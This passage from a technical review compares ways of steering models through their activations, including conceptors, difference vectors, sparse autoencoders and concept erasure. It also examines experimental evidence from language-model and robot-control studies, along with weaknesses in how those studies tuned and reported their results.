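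The second pair gave clearer results. AND raised the answer about both subjects from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion and not LGBTQ rights" raised the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the one about LGBTQ rights from 0.31 to 0.22. The abortion conceptor alone had raised its answer only to 0.25. The "and not" result is the study's best evidence for finer control, because the edit strengthened one concept while weakening a closely related one.

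The experiment compared conceptors only with the unsteered model. It did not test combinations of vectors, and a natural baseline would be the vector for abortion minus some multiple of the vector for LGBTQ rights. The results for AND may also depend on how the software treats eigenvalues near zero, because each concept has only 200 sentences for 2,304 dimensions.

### What remains when the matrix is removed

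An affine conceptor edit has a centre, a gain and a matrix, and comparing it with an unsteered model tests all three together. In October 2026, Razdan and Balamurugan isolated the matrix. They started from an edit meant to suppress a trait:

h → m + β(I − C)(h − m)

Here m is the average activation when the model has been told to show the trait, and C is fitted to the variation around that average. The control keeps the same centre and gain but sets C to zero:

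h → m + β(h − m)

They set the aperture to 0.05 and the gain to 2, as Postmus and Abreu had done for GPT-J. At a gain of 2, the control simplifies to h + (h − m), which moves each activation h directly away from the trait's average m, doubling its distance from that average.

The name "complement" suggests a filter that shrinks the trait's directions, but the gain can undo the shrinking. If λ is the variance of the examples along one of C's directions, the full edit multiplies a deviation along that direction by

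β / (1 + α²λ)

With α = 0.05 and β = 2, the multiplier is below 1 only when λ is greater than 400. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted conceptors for seven traits in three models, and all 21 edits enlarged every direction by a factor of at least 1.66. On held-out activations, the matrix changed the result by only 0.1% to 7.8% of the distance the control moved the activations.

To see whether this small correction mattered, they generated answers with and without the matrix for four traits: sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and apathy. The two answers in each of the 480 pairs used the same question and random seed. The texts differed in 285 pairs, so the matrix did affect what the models wrote. But across the 12 combinations of model and trait, the average difference in trait scores ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points out of 100, with no consistent direction. Every 95% confidence interval included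 zero.

The control adds the term h − m, which averages μ₀ − m if ordinary activations average μ₀. This average is a difference vector pointing away from the trait, with ordinary text as the baseline. At these settings, much of what looks like conceptor steering may therefore be steering with a difference vector, plus an enlargement of each activation's deviation from μ₀. The enlargement can backfire, because an activation that shows more of the trait than the examples' average would end up showing still more.

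The matrix might still be useful at other settings. Four of the 21 edits shrank at least one direction at an aperture of 0.2, and all 21 did at an aperture of 2. In one case at 0.2, the matrix's correction reached 55% of the control's movement. Razdan and Balamurugan measured only the geometry at these apertures and did not generate text.

The behavioural evidence is also limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters, and some of the confidence intervals were wide enough to include an effect of 10 points or more. The scores also depended on which language model was the judge. On a smaller sample, the matrix raised sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 1.5B by 18 points according to one judge and lowered it by 10 according to another.

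The edit also differs from those in the two earlier studies, which multiply by C instead of I − C and don't centre on the target. The result can't be applied to them directly, but the same kind of control can. For example, the two-pole conceptor could be compared with one fitted to 200 unrelated sentences. If both produced similar win ratios, the effect would come from projecting onto any set of sentences, not from the concept.

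Razdan and Balamurugan also tried other ways of using the correlations that a difference vector ignores. One was Fisher's linear discriminant, which adjusts the difference vector for how the examples vary within each set. It combined trait suppression and coherence better than the plain difference vector in only 2 of 21 settings. Using the examples' correlations therefore doesn't always improve steering, although a single adjusted direction is much simpler than a conceptor.

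### Shrinking a concept or erasing it

Someone who wants to suppress a trait could also try to erase it from the activations. Erasure methods aim to prevent any new linear probe from detecting a concept, which a conceptor with a finite aperture can't guarantee.

In Razdan and Balamurugan's tests, the erasure method LEACE lowered probe accuracy to 66.3%. LEACE makes the average activation the same with and without the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. When the averages are equal, no linear probe can detect the concept in the data used to fit LEACE. The averages don't match exactly on new examples, which may be why accuracy stayed above the 50% expected from guessing.

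An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction the classifier uses. Removing 20 directions this way reduced accuracy to 66.9%, about the same as LEACE, but changed the activations about seven times as much by squared distance. Removing 20 random directions left accuracy at 89.1%, so the loss of information was specific to the traits.

*MIDSTEER*, a 2026 paper on the theory of steering, proves that the standard way of using a difference vector to steer a model away from an unwanted behaviour is a special case of the erasure method LEACE. Erasure may therefore be a natural next step for people who use difference vectors to suppress a behaviour. But Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate any text after erasing a trait, so their results don't show whether the models would have stopped displaying it.

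## What happens when all three are tried on the same task?

The experiments so far have compared either SAEs or conceptors with difference vectors, but not with each other. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested all three on the same tasks, using models that control robots instead of writing text. Conceptors had the highest average success rate in all seven combinations of model and benchmark. However, conceptors had more settings to choose from, and each SAE was trained on very little data.

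### The robots and their tasks

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Miao and colleagues tested three of them: π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, the related π0-FAST, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. They also tested Diffusion Policy, a robot controller that isn't a VLA model.

In π0.5, a pretrained vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction. A smaller transformer, the action expert, turns this information into movements, starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. The researchers steered the action expert's own residual stream, which has 1,024 entries per activation. π0-FAST instead produces movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates text.

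The study used three simulated benchmarks. MetaWorld has short tabletop tasks, such as pushing an object with a stick. LIBERO-10 has ten longer tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a coffee pot on it. RoboCasa changes the kitchen's layout, objects and lighting on every run, and the study used seven of its tasks.

For each task, the researchers planned to use 15 runs to fit the steering methods and choose their settings, then 30 runs with new starting conditions to test them. The simulator labelled each run a success or a failure. Fully trained models almost always succeed on MetaWorld and LIBERO-10, so the researchers used early versions of π0.5 for those benchmarks, taken after 5,000 and 2,000 of 30,000 fine-tuning steps, respectively. The results on those two benchmarks therefore show how well steering can improve an undertrained model. On RoboCasa, the fully trained models failed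 often enough to test steering on them.

### Success AND NOT failure

Miao and colleagues fitted one conceptor to the activations from successful runs and another to those from failed runs. They combined the two with the logical operations for conceptors:

C = C_success AND (NOT C_failure) = (C_success⁻¹ + (I − C_failure)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Suppose two directions have eigenvalues (0.9, 0.9) in the success conceptor and (0.9, 0.1) in the failure conceptor. Activations vary a lot along the first direction in both successes and failures, but along the second only in successes. NOT turns the failure eigenvalues into (0.1, 0.9). AND then gives 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.1 − 1) = 0.10 for the first direction and 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.9 − 1) = 0.82 for the second. The combined filter suppresses the shared direction and keeps the one specific to success.

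The edit blends this filter with the identity matrix:

h → (1 − β)h + βCh

The best gain β was 0.1 or 0.3 in over 90% of cases. At 0.1, the edit multiplies the shared direction by 0.91 and the success direction by 0.98. A direction that varies only in failures has eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.9, and the edit multiplies it by 0.905, only slightly less than the shared direction. In practice, the edit shrinks nearly every direction by about a tenth and leaves a few almost unchanged.

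The researchers subtracted each set's average activation before fitting its conceptor, so the conceptor describes only how activations vary around that average. It leaves out the difference between the average activations for successes and failures, which is what a difference vector records. The two methods use different parts of the same data, so they could complement each other, but the study didn't test them together.

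The software can also affect the result when there are few successful runs. The published code inverts matrices with a pseudoinverse, which treats the inverse of a zero eigenvalue as zero. If successes don't vary at all along some direction and the failure eigenvalue is 0.1, the correct result is 0, but the pseudoinverse gives 1/(0 + 1/0.9 − 1) = 9. Whether this happens in practice depends on rounding errors. The paper reports no numerical problems and states that all eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1.

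### Results by model and benchmark

The table shows the average success rate for each method. The researchers either used one conceptor throughout or fitted a separate one for each refinement step.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Difference vector | SAE | One conceptor | Conceptor per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
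| π0.5, MetaWorld | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The largest gains were for π0.5 on LIBERO-10, where difference vectors added 0.04 to the success rate, SAEs 0.17 and conceptors 0.33 to 0.37. (For MetaWorld, the paper's text says that π0.5 improved from 0.57 to 0.82, while its main table gives 0.69 and 0.94. The text averages over 26 tasks and the table over ten. The gain is 0.25 in both.)

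Miao and colleagues tested whether each method beat the unsteered model, but not whether conceptors beat SAEs. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10 and MetaWorld, the gap between the single conceptor and the SAE is 0.16 or 0.17, which is too large to be due to chance alone. The other five gaps are between 0.03 and 0.08, and most of them could be due to chance alone.

SAEs did better than difference vectors in six of the seven rows, the reverse of the AxBench result. AxBench steered with one latent per concept, whereas here the SAE direction came from the same successes and failures as the difference vector.

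Conceptors didn't score highest on every task. For GR00T, the SAE was best at setting up a coffee mug, scoring 0.40 while the best conceptor scored 0.33. For π0-FAST, the SAE was best on four of the ten MetaWorld tasks, including closing a tap, where it always succeeded and the best conceptor scored 0.81. In an additional comparison on π0.5, difference vectors never beat the conceptor according to the paper, but its table shows two tasks where they did. On one of these, pulling a lever, the difference vector scored 0.80 and the conceptor 0.60.

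The success conceptor alone did about as well as the combined filter on three of the seven rows. For π0.5 on RoboCasa, it scored 0.56. On LIBERO-10 with the same model, it scored only 0.63, so subtracting failure seems to help only in some settings.

The researchers also tried π0.5 on a real robot arm, with 15 trials each of opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. Conceptor steering raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points on average. For the microwave, the success rate reached 46% with a conceptor fitted to a single successful run. The researchers didn't test difference vectors or SAEs on the arm, so these trials show that conceptors can work outside a simulator but not that they work better than the other two methods.

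### How equal was the tuning?

Miao and colleagues fixed the layer in advance for difference vectors and SAEs, and tried four strengths per task. They chose the best strength on the same runs they used for the final score. For conceptors, they searched up to 240 combinations of layer, aperture, gain and way of applying the filter per task.

They say that they chose the conceptor settings on the fitting runs and scored them on 30 separate ones, but several details in the paper don't fit this account:

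- The unsteered scores for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 match the success counts in the 15 fitting runs.
- All 30 conceptor scores for the same model and benchmark are multiples of 1/15, although about half of the scores from 30 runs should fall between those values.
- An appendix describes the LIBERO-10 settings as "oracle-selected", meaning that they had the best success rate of all the settings tried.

If the researchers did pick settings by their final scores, a larger search would have produced higher scores even without a better method. Suppose a robot's success rate is 0.60 at every setting, and each setting gets 15 independent runs. The best of four settings would average 0.73, the best of nine 0.78 and the best of 30 about 0.84. The published LIBERO-10 scores for each type of conceptor come from a search over about 30 settings, so this effect could account for up to 0.11 of the 0.16 gap between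 the single conceptor and the SAE. On MetaWorld, π0.5 had only nine settings per type of conceptor, all at the layer used for the other methods. The effect could explain about 0.05 of the 0.17 gap there, so MetaWorld is the better evidence for conceptors.

The paper also describes a way to choose settings by testing only 7 to 18 per task. The method picks the layer with the highest quota, then an aperture at which the success and failure conceptors overlap by a suitable amount. It achieves 92% to 93% of the best setting's success rate. At that percentage, the single conceptor's scores in the table would drop to about 0.70 for both π0.5 on LIBERO-10 and GR00T. That is still above the SAE's 0.60 for π0.5, but almost the same as its 0.69 for GR00T.

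In a control experiment, the researchers kept the conceptor's eigenvalues but replaced its directions with random ones. Over 26 MetaWorld tasks, the randomized conceptor scored 0.55 and the real one 0.80, compared with 0.58 without steering. The directions therefore matter, and searching over settings doesn't explain the whole gain.

The paper gives individual results for only ten of those tasks, mostly ones on which π0.5 usually failed. On these ten, the averages were 0.36 without steering, 0.50 with a difference vector, 0.61 with the random filter and 0.79 with the conceptor. Random directions thus produced more than half of the conceptor's gain on these tasks. Some of the random filter's gain may come from picking the best setting, and some from shrinking the activations, regardless of direction.

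Miao and colleagues also report that a conceptor fitted to one task often improves another. Reusing conceptors would save work, but this transfer would also suggest that they are not very specific. The published gains can't be correct as labelled. For example, one transferred conceptor is listed as raising the success rate for putting cheese and butter in a basket by 0.80 from an unsteered rate of 0.60, which would bring it to 1.40.

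### A weak test of SAEs

Most SAE studies of language models train the SAE on millions or billions of activations from varied text. Miao and colleagues instead trained a separate SAE for each task, using only the activations from that task's 15 fitting runs. Training each SAE took about one hour on a GPU. For π0.5, the SAE had 4,096 latents, of which 64 could be active at once.

On MetaWorld, π0.5 plans about ten times per run and takes ten refinement steps each time. Fifteen runs therefore give about 1,500 activations if the researchers averaged over the tokens in each planned movement, as they did for the difference vector, and tens of thousands if they didn't. An SAE trained on so little varied data could memorise much of it. The researchers required every SAE to explain at least 80% of the variance in held-out activations, but these came from the same runs as the training data, and neighbouring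 moments in a run look much alike.

They then combined the latents into one steering vector:

v = Σ_kept (z̄₊ − z̄₋)_i d_i

Here z̄₊ and z̄₋ are the average codes for successes and failures, and d_i is latent i's decoder direction. They kept latents that were active on at least 0.5% of activations and whose average in one set was at most half that in the other. They scaled v to length 1 and added a multiple of it to every activation at the chosen layer.

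Decoding the full difference in average codes returns the difference vector, apart from reconstruction error, so a vector built from so many latents is close to a filtered difference vector. SAEs may have beaten difference vectors here because of this filtering, or because they were tested at strengths up to 2 and difference vectors only up to 1. The study didn't test clamping, where the size of the edit depends on the input. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the main reason for using an SAE, which is to find a few meaningful latents and edit them separately.

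### Do the results apply to language models?

Searches of arXiv found no study that compares all three methods on a language model. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared conceptors with two kinds of vector but did not test an SAE, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not test conceptors. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares individual SAE decoder directions with activation differences averaged over pairs of examples, but does not include conceptors. These studies used different tasks and measures of success, so their results can't be combined into a ranking.

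The robot results are relevant because the action expert is a transformer, and the edits work on its residual stream in the same way. But conceptors may be better suited to robot control than to writing. Each filter is built from activations on one narrow task, and the robot is judged only on whether it completes that task. A filter that removed unrelated information could leave the robot's success rate unchanged but badly damage an essay or a conversation.

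Of the four models, π0-FAST is the most like a language model, because it generates tokens one at a time. The conceptor's lead over the SAE was fairly small on this model, at 0.08 on LIBERO-10 and 0.03 on MetaWorld. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the same kind of blend with the identity matrix on Gemma 2, and a typical setting did no better than leaving the model unsteered. However, they used higher gains and fitted the conceptor to both poles of a concept instead of contrasting them. Two of the robot study's researchers also worked on that paper, so independent replication would be valuable in both fields.

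AxBench would be a good benchmark for comparing all three methods. It provides 72 responses with each concept and 72 without, which is enough to compute a difference vector, choose latents from an existing SAE and fit a conceptor to each set. The comparison should try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using different instructions from those used for the final score.

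### What each tool requires

The three tools would suit different users even if they steered equally well. The table compares what each one needs, and its memory figures assume a model whose activations have 4,096 entries.

| | Difference vector | SAE | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Two contrasting sets | None for training, but labels or examples to choose latents | One set, or two for AND NOT |
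| Cost to build | Running the model on the examples | Training on up to billions of activations, unless a public SAE exists | Running the model on the examples, then one matrix inversion |
| Memory | 16 KB | About 1 GB with 32,768 latents | 67 MB |
| Main settings | Layer and gain | Layer, choice of SAE, latents, and gain or clamped value | Layer, aperture, gain and centring |
| Readability | One direction without a label | Many labelled latents, though labels can be wrong | Many directions without labels, each with an eigenvalue |
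| Combining concepts | Add or subtract vectors | Edit several latents | AND, OR and NOT |

Conceptors are quick to build. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues needed less than 30 seconds on one GPU to compare layers using 100 pairs of sentences. Fitting one conceptor for the robot models, which have smaller widths, took at most a few seconds on an ordinary processor. The number of examples may be a bigger constraint than computing time, because a conceptor can't have more non-zero eigenvalues than the number of examples used to build it. Postmus and Abreu list as a limitation that conceptors need more data than simple vectors.

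The full SAE is by far the largest of the three, but steering doesn't require all of it. To clamp one latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, the user needs only that latent's row of encoder weights, its decoder direction and a few scalars, about 33 KB in total. Searching for new features still requires the whole SAE.

All three edits are fast. When Miao and colleagues timed them on π0.5, each added 30 to 32 milliseconds to a calculation that took 127 milliseconds without steering. Most of that was the fixed time needed to interrupt the model to edit its activations. Elsewhere, the paper gives the conceptor's overhead as under 1%, apparently counting only the matrix multiplication. In a language model of width 4,096, a conceptor adds about 17 million multiplications per token, which is tiny for a model with 8 billion parameters.

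Postmus and Abreu suggest avoiding even that extra computation by multiplying the conceptor into the next layer's attention weights. The residual stream would still carry the unfiltered activation past those weights to later layers, so the edit wouldn't be quite the same. Changing the weights would also make it harder to steer only some of the prompts in a batch.

The aperture is an extra setting that difference vectors don't have, though it may not always need much tuning. In Postmus and Abreu's word tasks, an aperture of 0.1 was best or close to best in every experiment. They caution that this may not hold for other models and tasks.

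Conceptors have the most developed rules for combining concepts, but the other tools can combine them too. Clamping two latents adds two separate edits to the activation, and users can add difference vectors with any weights. In Postmus and Abreu's tests, combining conceptors with AND worked better than combining vectors. On one compound task, giving the French translation of a word's antonym, AND even beat a vector computed from examples of that task.
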